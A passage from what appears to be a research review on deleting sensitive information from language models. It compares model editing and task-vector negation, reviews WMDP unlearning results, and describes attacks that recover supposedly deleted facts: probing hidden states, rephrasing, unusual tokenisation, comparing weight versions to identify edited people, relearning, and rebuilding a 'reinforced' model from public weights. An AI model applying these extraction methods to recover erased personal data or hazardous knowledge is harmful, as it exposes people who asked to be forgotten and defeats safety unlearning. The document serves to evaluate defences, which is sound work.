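*Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* argues that silence is not enough in the last two cases. Patil, Hase and Bansal think it is a problem if a model can describe how to make a bioweapon, even if it refrains from doing so. They also doubt that training a model to refuse would satisfy a law that requires a developer to remove someone's data. They proposed editing the weights because this should, in principle, protect against any future prompt and against people who have the model's files. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* sorts unlearning into three levels and says editing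 methods achieve only behavioural suppression, which is close to silence.

### Twenty guesses at a deleted fact

Patil and colleagues attacked edited models to test whether the deleted facts could still be recovered. In their threat model, the attacker draws up a list of candidate answers, usually 20, and succeeds if the right one is on it. They had three situations in mind. A thief may be able to try several passwords, a harasser can write to several possible e-mail addresses at once, and a person who has asked a developer to delete their work address would hardly be satisfied if a simple method always produced a short list containing it.

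The main experiments used GPT-J and facts it could already complete with a single token. Of these facts, 587 came from CounterFact, a set of factual statements, and 454 from zsRE, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. Patil and colleagues deleted one fact at a time, so the results don't reflect the damage that builds up over many edits.

Two of their extraction attacks need the model's files. Both convert the hidden states in the middle layers into token scores, much as REVS does with each layer's output, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. One attack collects the four most probable tokens at each of five layers. The other collects two tokens at each of ten layers, choosing those whose probability rises most from one layer to the next. A third attack only requires querying the model. It uses another model to rephrase the prompt in four ways and samples five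 answers to each.

The table gives results for GPT-J on CounterFact. The column for internal states shows the attack based on rising probabilities, which was the more successful of the two in every row. The last column shows how much accuracy the model lost on neighbouring facts.

| Edit | Old answer found in internal states | Old answer found by rephrasing | Loss on neighbouring facts (points) |
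|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, dummy word | 37.7% | 29.0% | 3.8 |
| ROME, wrong answer | 99.8% | 20.1% | 9.6 |
| ROME, lower the old answer's probability | 25.4% | 22.8% | 8.7 |
| ROME, flatten the middle layers' predictions | 2.4% | 27.9% | 6.3 |
| MEMIT, dummy word | 72.6% | 49.3% | 1.0 |
| MEMIT, lower the old answer's probability | 46.2% | 34.1% | 3.3 |
| MEMIT, flatten the middle layers' predictions | 39.0% | 50.8% | 3.3 |

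The ROME edits scored almost perfectly on the usual measure. The edit that inserted the dummy word achieved 99.6% of the possible increase in that word's probability. An attacker with the model's files and a single guess would still have found the old answer 18% of the time. On zsRE, one attack recovered 89% of the facts that MEMIT had replaced with the dummy word.

The edit target strongly affected how many old answers remained in the internal states. The more natural reply, "I don't know", left 55.9% of them, compared with 37.7% for the dummy word. Wrong answers were worst on CounterFact, where they left almost 100%, but they left 45% on zsRE. It is unclear why.

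One of the attacks worked best at layers 17 to 21, well after layer 6, where ROME made its edit. This fits Hase and colleagues' conjecture that an edit in one layer overrides what other layers contribute.

These percentages probably overstate how much the edited model remembers. Many of the answers are places, such as Spain, and a model that had never learned the fact could include the right country among 20 guesses. Patil and colleagues did not compare the edited model with one like that. Their tests measure whether an attacker can get the answer, which is what matters to a person in hiding, but they don't separate memory from guessing.

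### What the defences cost

The most effective defence against attacks on internal states edits the model so that its predictions in both the middle and last layers are spread as evenly as possible over the vocabulary. With ROME, it reduced the success of the strongest attack from 37.7% to 2.4%. Patil and colleagues write in their introduction that the defence did no further damage to the model's knowledge, which is true compared with lowering the old answer's probability. However, the loss on neighbouring facts was still 6.3 points, against 3.8 for the dummy word.

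A related defence keeps the old answer out of the most probable tokens at each layer. With this defence, the attack it was designed to stop succeeded 4.4% of the time, but the attack based on rising probabilities still succeeded 20.3% of the time.

Neither defence did much against rephrased prompts. Adding five paraphrases to the edit helped only if the attacker used exactly the same ones. A much stronger edit reduced the leaks but lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts by 27.8 points.

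In Llama-2-7B, flattening the predictions reduced the success rate of attacks on internal states to below 5%, but rephrasing still recovered 52.9% of the answers, and a single edit lowered the model's score on neighbouring facts by about 17 points. In GPT-2 XL, the same defence raised the success rate of the attack based on rising probabilities from 34.3% to 41.4%.

The 2023 study by Patil and colleagues covered models with at most seven billion parameters. The methods they attacked remain in use, and researchers have since found other ways to recover edited facts from newer models.

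### The same words in different tokens

A language model's tokeniser splits each prompt into tokens in one standard way, but the same string can usually be split in many other ways. Models are trained almost entirely on the standard tokenisation but often still work with the others. ROME and MEMIT compute the subject's key from the standard tokenisation. A different tokenisation gives the edited layer a somewhat different key, so the edit may have little effect.

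Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Remember*, tested whether cutting the prompt could bring back the old answer in five models with 8 to 13 billion parameters. They used six editing and unlearning techniques, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and tried 30 random cuts of the prompt for each fact. On average, 38.6% of the cuts brought back the old answer, with rates from about 20% to 59% across combinations of model, technique and dataset.

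The average should be compared with the unedited model's, because an unusual cut can make an unedited model answer wrongly too. When Baser and colleagues asked Llama 3 about real authors, 70.1% of the unusual cuts gave the right answer before a MEMIT edit and 43.8% did afterwards. The edit therefore reduced the share of cuts that gave the right answer by a little over a third.

They also built an automated attack that needs only the edited model. It distinguished edited facts from unedited ones with an F1 score of 84.2%. For edits that had worked on the standard cut, its top guess was the old answer 60.9% of the time, and its top five guesses included the old answer 74.5% of the time. The attacker must be able to choose how the text is cut and read the model's internal states. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can do both, but a company that offers its model only through a website can enforce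 the standard cut.

As a defence, Baser and colleagues used the cuts that had recovered the fact in further rounds of MEMIT edits. Four rounds reduced the share of successful cuts from 32% to 4%, but made the side effects on neighbouring facts 8.6 times as large. Fine-tuning resisted unusual cuts better than editing did, but its side effects were 5.2 times as large. Task-vector negation was not among the six techniques.

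### An update can name the person it protects

A locate-and-edit method builds its change to the weights from the keys of the edited subjects. Anyone who has both the old and new versions of a model can find this change by subtracting one from the other. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* that the change contains a fingerprint of the subjects, and they use it to identify them.

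The attack needs a list of candidate names that includes the right ones. For batches of 10 to 100 edits made with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, it identified at least 93% of the edited subjects on average in GPT-J, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. An attacker who could see only the two versions' output probabilities found between 43% and 69% of the subjects after 100 edits to Llama 3.

The attack next works out which question each edit answered and asks the old model that question. After 100 MEMIT edits to Llama 3, its first guess at the original answer was right for 32% of CounterFact's facts, and its first 20 guesses included the answer for 74%. For zsRE, the figures were 7% and 42%.

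Someone who has the old model already has the fact, but the update can help them find it. Suppose a developer edits the fictional Marit Oskendal out of a downloadable model and publishes the new version. Thousands of computers still hold the old version, which can generate claims about millions of people. An attacker with her name on a list could compare the two versions and identify her as someone who wanted to be forgotten.

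Sun and colleagues proposed a defence that mixes the keys of unrelated real subjects into the update without changing its effect on the edited subjects. They measured protection by the average rank the attack gave the true subjects. A perfect attack on 100 edits would give an average rank of 50.5. Against MEMIT on Llama 3, the attack's average was 50.8 without the defence and 394 with it at a fairly strong setting, and the edits worked just as well. At a still stronger setting, the success rate of AlphaEdit's edits fell to 46%.

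The defence also harms the decoys, because the model made up more about them as the camouflage got stronger. It hides only who the edits were about. The original model still contains the fact, and the edited one may too.

Edits can leave traces that are detectable without the original model. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the simple structure of ROME's change to identify which layer was edited, and the edited matrix to identify the kind of relation, such as a person's birthplace. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) made 100 edits to GPT-2 XL, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, then reversed chosen ones, one at a time or 50 at once. Reversal worked about as well as editing the same facts again. The method shrinks parts of the edited weights without teaching the model anything new, so any old answer it restores must have survived the edit.

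### Side memories leave the original whole

GRACE and WISE leave the pretrained weights (in WISE, the main memory) unchanged so that a developer can keep adding edits without the damage that repeated changes to the same weights cause. They are not designed to make a fact irrecoverable.

Whether the edit hides the fact depends on who has the model's files. A person using the model through a website sees the edited answer if the system recognises the question. An employee, a thief or anyone who downloads the model can run the original weights without the edit, and needs no extraction attack to do so.

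Hossain and Kagal's TOFU test suggests what someone who bypassed WISE's side memory would see. When the software skipped that memory as the model wrote its answers, the answers' overlap with the correct text on the forget set was between 0.965 and 0.986.

The stored edits may also reveal what they are about. GRACE's keys are the hidden states that the edited prompts produced, so somebody with a list of names could probably identify the edited ones by comparing the keys with the hidden states for each name. This is an inference from GRACE's design, not a reported result. Even if the comparison failed, a developer that keeps the main memory would still have the data it was asked to erase.

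### A refusal can reveal the request

Baser and colleagues include privacy in their definition of unlearning. Someone who queries the model should not be able to tell a deleted fact from one the model never learned. A refusal can fail this test even if the fact is gone.

Suppose a model tends to guess when it doesn't know something, so it names a plausible clinic when asked where an unfamiliar dental technician works. If it answers "I don't know" only for Marit Oskendal, that suggests somebody intervened. If it refused to discuss her finances but answered questions about her school, that would suggest which fact she wanted to hide.

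A refusal reveals less about whether someone requested deletion if the model also often refuses questions about other people. Suppose that one person in a thousand has asked for deletion and that the model refuses 95% of questions about them. If it also refuses 5% of questions about everybody else, a refusal raises the chance that the person made a request from 0.1% to only 1.9%. If it refuses just 0.1% of questions about everybody else, the chance rises to 49%.

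A dummy word would be even more revealing, since no ordinary model answers a question about a person with "dummy". A wrong answer would blend in better, despite its other drawbacks. A developer could instead train the model to decline all such questions about private individuals. A refusal would then not reveal who had asked for a deletion, though the fact might still be in the weights.

### Few tests of subtracted task vectors

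There is very little evidence on whether task-vector negation deletes a fact or hides it. In one of the few relevant tests, Cai and colleagues' rounding test of PerTA, a little of the forgotten text came back. Apparently no one has published a test of whether a negated language model can relearn what it lost, or whether the subtraction can be reversed without the original vector. The closest evidence comes from other unlearning methods.

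A relearning test fine-tunes the unlearned model briefly and checks whether the forgotten knowledge returns. The fine-tuning must not teach the answers again. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle several kinds of input, such as images and text, therefore trains on material related to the forgotten facts but never on the test questions. The facts used for fine-tuning also must not let the model infer the ones being tested. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) points out that a model trained on half of a list of basketball players could reasonably conclude that the others play basketball too. Even with these precautions, a tester needs to know how quickly a model retrained without the forgotten data would learn the same material.

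Relearning can almost entirely reverse unlearning by gradient ascent. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that, in a test on Yi-6B, unlearning reduced the score on the forgotten task from 78.9 to 0. The score stayed at about 0 after rounding the weights to four bits, adding examples to the prompt or using adversarial prompts, but further training raised it to 78.2.

How well an edit resists relearning seems to depend on which weights it changes. When *Mechanistic Unlearning* used causal tracing to choose the weights, relearning recovered much of the forgotten knowledge. When it chose them another way, relearning recovered only about 20%. The comparison is about where to edit, so it does not measure how well edits made with ROME's or MEMIT's formula resist relearning.

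Rounding a model's weights brings knowledge back mainly when unlearning has barely changed them. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) describes earlier work in which rounding to four or eight bits increased the forgotten knowledge a model retained by up to four times, because training-based methods often use small learning rates to protect the model's other abilities. The paper's own attempt to reproduce this attack had little effect.

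These results suggest that rounding a negated model's weights could easily erase a very short task vector, which recipe A can produce when the target model has already memorised the text. A longer vector, as in recipe B, would probably survive rounding, but relearning might still undo the edit. Subtraction moves the weights in the opposite direction to fine-tuning, so a little fine-tuning on similar text might move them back.

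Anyone who has the task vector and the negation coefficient can reverse the subtraction exactly by adding the scaled vector back to the weights. Someone with both versions of the model does not need the vector, because the difference between the two sets of weights is the vector multiplied by the coefficient.

With recipe B, that difference also isolates the deleted material. In the earlier two-weight example, the target model was (1.4, 1.7) and the unlearned model was (1.1, 1.7), a difference of (0.3, 0). Adding this to the base model's (1.0, 2.0) gives (1.3, 2.0), which is the forget-only model, fine-tuned on only the unwanted data. The base model is often public, so an outsider could reconstruct a model that specialises in exactly what the developer wanted to remove, without the list of candidate names that Sun and colleagues' attack requires.

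This follows from the formula when the coefficient is 1. PerTA would make the result less exact, because it multiplies each weight's change by a different number. To protect the people or publishers who asked for deletion, the developer would have to destroy the vector, the forget-only model and the old target model, but it cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

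## How do the two methods fare on hazardous knowledge?

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a score for task-vector negation, ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit on WMDP, the usual benchmark for hazardous knowledge. The closest evidence comes from models that researchers trained to stop giving harmful answers, from edits to medical knowledge and from edits to facts about athletes. It suggests that both methods would do badly, but it is not conclusive.

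### What WMDP measures

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), collected four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, so these cover knowledge that is closely related to dangerous knowledge or needed to learn it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The first version had 4,157 questions, and the version that *ICCU* (2026) describes has 3,668, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

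To check whether the public questions were a good proxy for hazardous knowledge, Li, Pan and colleagues held back 122 biology questions that contained sensitive information. Two models had similar accuracy on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning.

Successful unlearning should bring a model's WMDP score close to 25%, the score expected from random guessing, without lowering its general ability. Researchers usually measure general ability with MMLU, a set of about 14,000 questions on 57 academic and professional subjects. *ICCU* notes that much of the hazardous knowledge comes from pretraining, so researchers unlearn it directly from the released model. They have no retrained model to compare with, so WMDP can't show whether a model behaves as if it had never seen the data.

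Li, Pan and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows. But a low score doesn't show that the knowledge has left the weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowered a model's score on the cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, with MMLU almost unchanged, by redirecting its hidden states while it ran. The weights stayed the same, so anyone with the model's files could leave out the redirection. High scores can mislead too, because a model can do well on the biology questions by exploiting the multiple-choice format (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025).

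### Which methods researchers have tested

Li, Pan and colleagues compared three existing methods with their own, CUT, on Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model. The existing methods were LLMU, which is based on gradient ascent; SCRUB, which trains the model to move away from its original behaviour on the forget set and stay close to it elsewhere; and SSD, which shrinks the weights that matter most for the forget set.

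| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| LLMU | 59.5% | 38.2% | 45.2% |
| SCRUB | 45.2% | 38.4% | 53.7% |
| SSD | 55.2% | 34.0% | 41.5% |
| CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |

The paper that introduced CUT used neither task-vector negation nor a locate-and-edit method as a baseline. It does cite task arithmetic as one of the ideas behind CUT, and it lists Meng and colleagues' work among methods that erase particular samples or facts but not whole domains.

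CUT starts with two prompts, one telling the model that it is a novice in a hazardous subject and the other that it is an expert. The difference between the resulting hidden states gives a direction meant to represent not knowing the subject. Fine-tuning then pushes the model's hidden states in that direction on hazardous text and keeps them close to the original model's on Wikipedia text. Later papers test a version called RMU, which pushes the hidden states towards random vectors. CUT's direction comes from the original model, so CUT doesn't require training a more knowledgeable model first, as task-vector negation does.

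CUT removed too much. Zephyr kept its knowledge of college biology and computer science but lost much of what it knew about introductory virology and computer security. Damage like this barely changes the MMLU average. If all 57 subjects counted equally and two of them fell from 60% to 25%, the average would fall by only about 1.2 points. CUT lowered it by 1.5 points.

Later comparisons have mostly covered training-based methods. *CRISP* (2025) compares its method with two others, RMU and ELM, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reports lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) uses more baselines, and its results show that a low WMDP score means little without a score for general ability.

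| | WMDP biology | MMLU after biology unlearning | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU after cybersecurity unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.6% | 57.7% | 44.7% | 57.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.0% | 26.9% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| NPO | 24.7% | 23.3% | 24.9% | 25.8% |
| RMU | 24.7% | 23.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| NSRU, the paper's own method | 27.3% | 56.5% | 27.7% | 57.5% |

After the first three methods, the model scored at about chance on everything. RMU's collapse is odd, since CUT had preserved MMLU on Zephyr, and the settings may explain it. NSRU trains the model towards a safe response chosen in advance, much like an edit target, and places a null-space constraint on the change, as AlphaEdit does. But it trains an adapter instead of calculating the change with a formula, so its success is only weak evidence that AlphaEdit would work too.

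### Why edits fit badly

ROME and MEMIT need a subject for each edit, but hazardous knowledge, like knowing how to bake bread, has no single subject. Baking involves yeast, flour, ovens, timing and judging when dough has risen enough. An edit that made the model refuse a question about yeast would change the key for yeast, which the model also needs for questions about brewing and biology. Even if a developer edited every fact in a recipe book, the model might still work out a method from the chemistry of fermentation. A model might reconstruct hazardous knowledge in the same way, and that knowledge overlaps with science that doctors and security staff use every day.

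A developer could instead make one edit for each WMDP question. The biology set would take 1,273 edits, far fewer than the 10,000 facts that Meng and colleagues changed at once, and the score might well fall to 25%. But the model would keep every hazardous fact that the questions left out. Li, Pan and colleagues ruled out this shortcut by assuming that the method has no access to the questions. Their forget sets were research papers and documents from GitHub. In *EvoMU* (2026), however, the forget set is the WMDP biology questions themselves. The 122 private questions would be a good check on any model edited question by question.

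Without the questions, someone would have to turn the papers into thousands of subject-relation-object statements. Some of the content would be lost, because a laboratory procedure is a sequence of steps and much of the cybersecurity set tests whether a model can reason about code.

The only evidence on how such edits affect general ability comes from medicine, where researchers were adding knowledge rather than removing it. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) made 20 or 50 edits with medical text of various lengths and then measured accuracy on MMLU, which was 60.7% before editing. Accuracy was between 58.1% and 60.0% after 50 AlphaEdit edits, but about 25%, no better than guessing, after 50 MEMIT edits. AlphaEdit's losses were usually larger on medical subjects than on others, by up to about two percentage points.

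If deletions behave like these insertions, MEMIT would fail on WMDP as gradient ascent did, by lowering both the WMDP and MMLU scores to chance. AlphaEdit might preserve the MMLU score, but its Wikipedia sample may well cover viruses and computer security. In that case it would also protect some of the hazardous facts, though nobody has measured how many.

Lin and colleagues come closest to testing these editors for safety purposes. They define sensitive information as inputs that may lead to harmful output, but the 1,000 deletions described earlier were of ordinary facts.

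### Why negation fits badly

When the knowledge comes from pretraining, recipe B has no clean base model to start from, so the developer would have to use recipe A and fine-tune the released model on hazardous text.

Recipe A did almost nothing to a model that could recite the Harry Potter novels, because the model had little left to learn from further training. A model that gets 65.5% of the biology questions right still has a lot to learn, so its vector would not be near zero. But fine-tuning changes the weights most where the model's predictions are worst, so the vector would mainly encode facts that the model did not already know. Subtracting it might have little effect on the model's accuracy on the two-thirds of questions it could already answer. This is an inference from the linear approximation, and a test with a range of negation coefficients could easily prove it wrong.

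The problem probably gets worse as models improve. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives biology scores of 86.4% for Llama 4 Maverick, 86.3% for gpt-oss-120b and 78.1% for its own model, all well above Zephyr's 65.5%. These models have more hazardous knowledge to remove and would learn less from the same papers.

Negation also creates a new risk, because the developer has to train a reinforced model that is better at the unwanted material than the original model. The added risk may be small if the forget set consists of published papers, since anyone with the original weights could do the same fine-tuning. It would be larger if experts had written or selected the text to cover a domain thoroughly.

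Deleting the reinforced model does not stop others from recovering it if both the original and the unlearned versions are public. With recipe A and a coefficient of 1, subtracting the unlearned weights from the original weights and adding the result to the original gives back the reinforced model. The developer would in effect have published a model more capable in the hazardous domain than the original it withdrew. This can't happen if the developer only ever releases the unlearned version.

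Zeng and colleagues list untruthfulness, toxicity, social bias and hallucination as the safety problems to which researchers have applied negation. All four are behaviors rather than bodies of knowledge.

*Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026), an audit of models that control a robot from camera images and instructions, gives some idea of what happens when the target is a skill. Subtracting a task vector suppressed the chosen task, but across five such tasks, nine others kept on average only 57.8% of their original success rate, and 52% from starting positions that had not been used to choose the coefficients. In one case, the subtraction was fairly harmless at a coefficient of 1 but caused an almost total collapse at 1.25. A robot's tasks share movements much as hazardous and ordinary biology share concepts, although the models are very different.

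### Subtracting harmful answers

In *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence that fine-tuning on harmful text and negating the result is not enough. They fine-tuned each model on a forget set of harmful questions and answers, subtracted the change once, and had GPT-4 judge the new answers.

Their own method, SKU (Selective Knowledge negation Unlearning), uses the same subtraction but changes the fine-tuning, which has three goals:

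1. The model learns to give the harmful answer to each harmful question.
2. It also learns to respond to each question with harmful answers that belong to other questions.
3. It learns to answer normal questions differently from the original model, so that subtracting the change should push its normal answers back towards the original.

The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B. The last column is perplexity, which here measures how unnatural the answers to normal questions are, as scored by a separate GPT-2 model.

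| Llama 2 7B | Harmful answers, questions in the forget set | Harmful answers, new questions | Perplexity on normal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57% | 55% | 19.8 |
| Plain task vector | 35% | 39% | 72.2 |
| SKU without the second goal | 28.5% | 32% | 22.9 |
| SKU without the third goal | 5.5% | 6% | 30.5 |
| SKU | 3% | 3.5% | 24.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 2% | 1% | over 1,000 |

Most of the improvement comes from the mismatched answers. Liu and colleagues think these answers give the model a more diverse stock of harmful knowledge to subtract. Another possible explanation is that they make the vector longer. The original model already gave harmful answers more than half the time, so training on the matching answers may have taught it little. The model can't predict which unrelated answer will follow a question, so the error on mismatched answers stays high and training keeps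 moving the weights. The paper doesn't report the vectors' lengths, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

The comparison may also understate what the plain vector can do. Liu and colleagues stopped fine-tuning at 1,000 steps and subtracted the vector with a coefficient of 1. The rate of harmful answers fell from 54% at 200 steps to 35% at 1,000, so more steps or a larger coefficient might have lowered it further, while making the normal answers somewhat worse. The plain vector also damaged fluency much less in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, where it raised perplexity from 19.5 to 26.4, compared with 24.3 for SKU. The harmful rate there was 37% for the plain vector and 3% for SKU.

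SKU kept the model fluent, but its answers to normal questions evidently changed a great deal. On BLEURT, which scores how similar in meaning two texts are, the original model's answers to these questions scored 0.85, while SKU's scored −1.21, close to the plain vector's −1.34. Perplexity measures fluency, so it can't show whether the answers were still correct.

It is also unclear how much these results reflect a loss of knowledge. The harmful questions were general, such as how to ruin a neighbour's lawn. GPT-4 counted refusals, blanks and irrelevant replies as harmless, so a model could pass without losing any knowledge. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test SKU against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Their experiment is therefore closer to the earlier one on toxic comments than to WMDP.

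### Finding where the knowledge is

Better ways of locating hazardous knowledge might make its removal last. *Mechanistic Unlearning* tested this idea in three models with seven to nine billion parameters, using a dataset of 1,567 athletes and their sports. It replaced the sport of 16 or 64 athletes with a wrong one by fine-tuning only part of the model, choosing that part in different ways.

One way was causal tracing. The other was to find the layers that retrieve the fact by training small classifiers, called probes, to predict an athlete's sport from the hidden states at each layer, and choosing the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly.

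The researchers retrained each edited model on the true sports of half of the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. This recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information when causal tracing had picked the components to edit, compared with about 20% when the lookup layers were edited. After causal-tracing edits, probes in the early layers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly.

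Only the edits to the lookup layers carried over to any real extent to multiple-choice questions, the format that WMDP uses. They produced the newly installed answer at a rate more than 40 points higher than the other edits did. A model could therefore seem to have forgotten a fact when it completes a sentence, but still pick the right answer from a list of four.

This is encouraging for facts, but the method depends on properties that a hazardous domain lacks. Probes were practical because they only had to distinguish three sports. CounterFact's answers don't fall into a few categories, so the researchers had to trace the paths between layers and analyse them by hand. Answers to hazardous questions don't fall into a few categories either, and some depend on reasoning that no lookup layer would store.

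The facts of a scientific domain also support one another, as the entries in a list of basketball players do, so a little retraining might restore much of the removed knowledge.

### The ordinary user and the determined one

The 2026 survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* identifies the minimum protection that would be a meaningful defence against each threat. For copied text, the model only has to stop producing the text. For personal data, unlearning must weaken the model's internal record of the data. For hazardous knowledge, the model must become equivalent to one retrained without the hazardous data, which the survey calls true forgetting. None of the methods it reviews reliably achieves this.

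Hazardous knowledge calls for a higher standard because someone who wants a weapon has a reason to keep trying after a chatbot refuses, while a reader who wants a free chapter of a novel will probably give up. The table compares what each kind of user can do with what is known about the two methods. Its evidence comes from harmful answers and ordinary facts, not from WMDP.

| Who is asking | What they can do | Task-vector negation | Locate-and-edit methods |
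|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot user | Ask questions | A plain vector left about a third of answers harmful in Llama 2, SKU about 3% | Protection only where the question uses an edited subject |
| Determined chatbot user | Reword questions, try jailbreaks | SKU untested against jailbreaks | Rewording has recovered edited facts |
| Someone with the model's files | Retrain the model, read its hidden states, compare versions | Exact reversal if the old version is available | Hidden states have revealed edited facts |

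Li, Pan and colleagues assumed that attackers see only the model's output and its token scores. They tested CUT with an automated jailbreak on one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The attack extracted the answers from the original 34-billion-parameter Yi model in under 50 steps. The unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours. The test was small, but nobody has tested a negated or edited model this much on hazardous material.

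They also propose that a developer could serve the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. This would make over-forgetting easier to tolerate. It would also suit task-vector negation better than most uses do, because the developer would keep the original anyway, and neither it nor the reinforced model would leave the company.

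None of this helps once the weights are public. Li, Pan and colleagues objected that users could put the knowledge back by fine-tuning, and this applies at least as strongly to a negated model. For open-weight models, *Deep Ignorance* argues for filtering hazardous text out of the pretraining data, so that there is less to recover.
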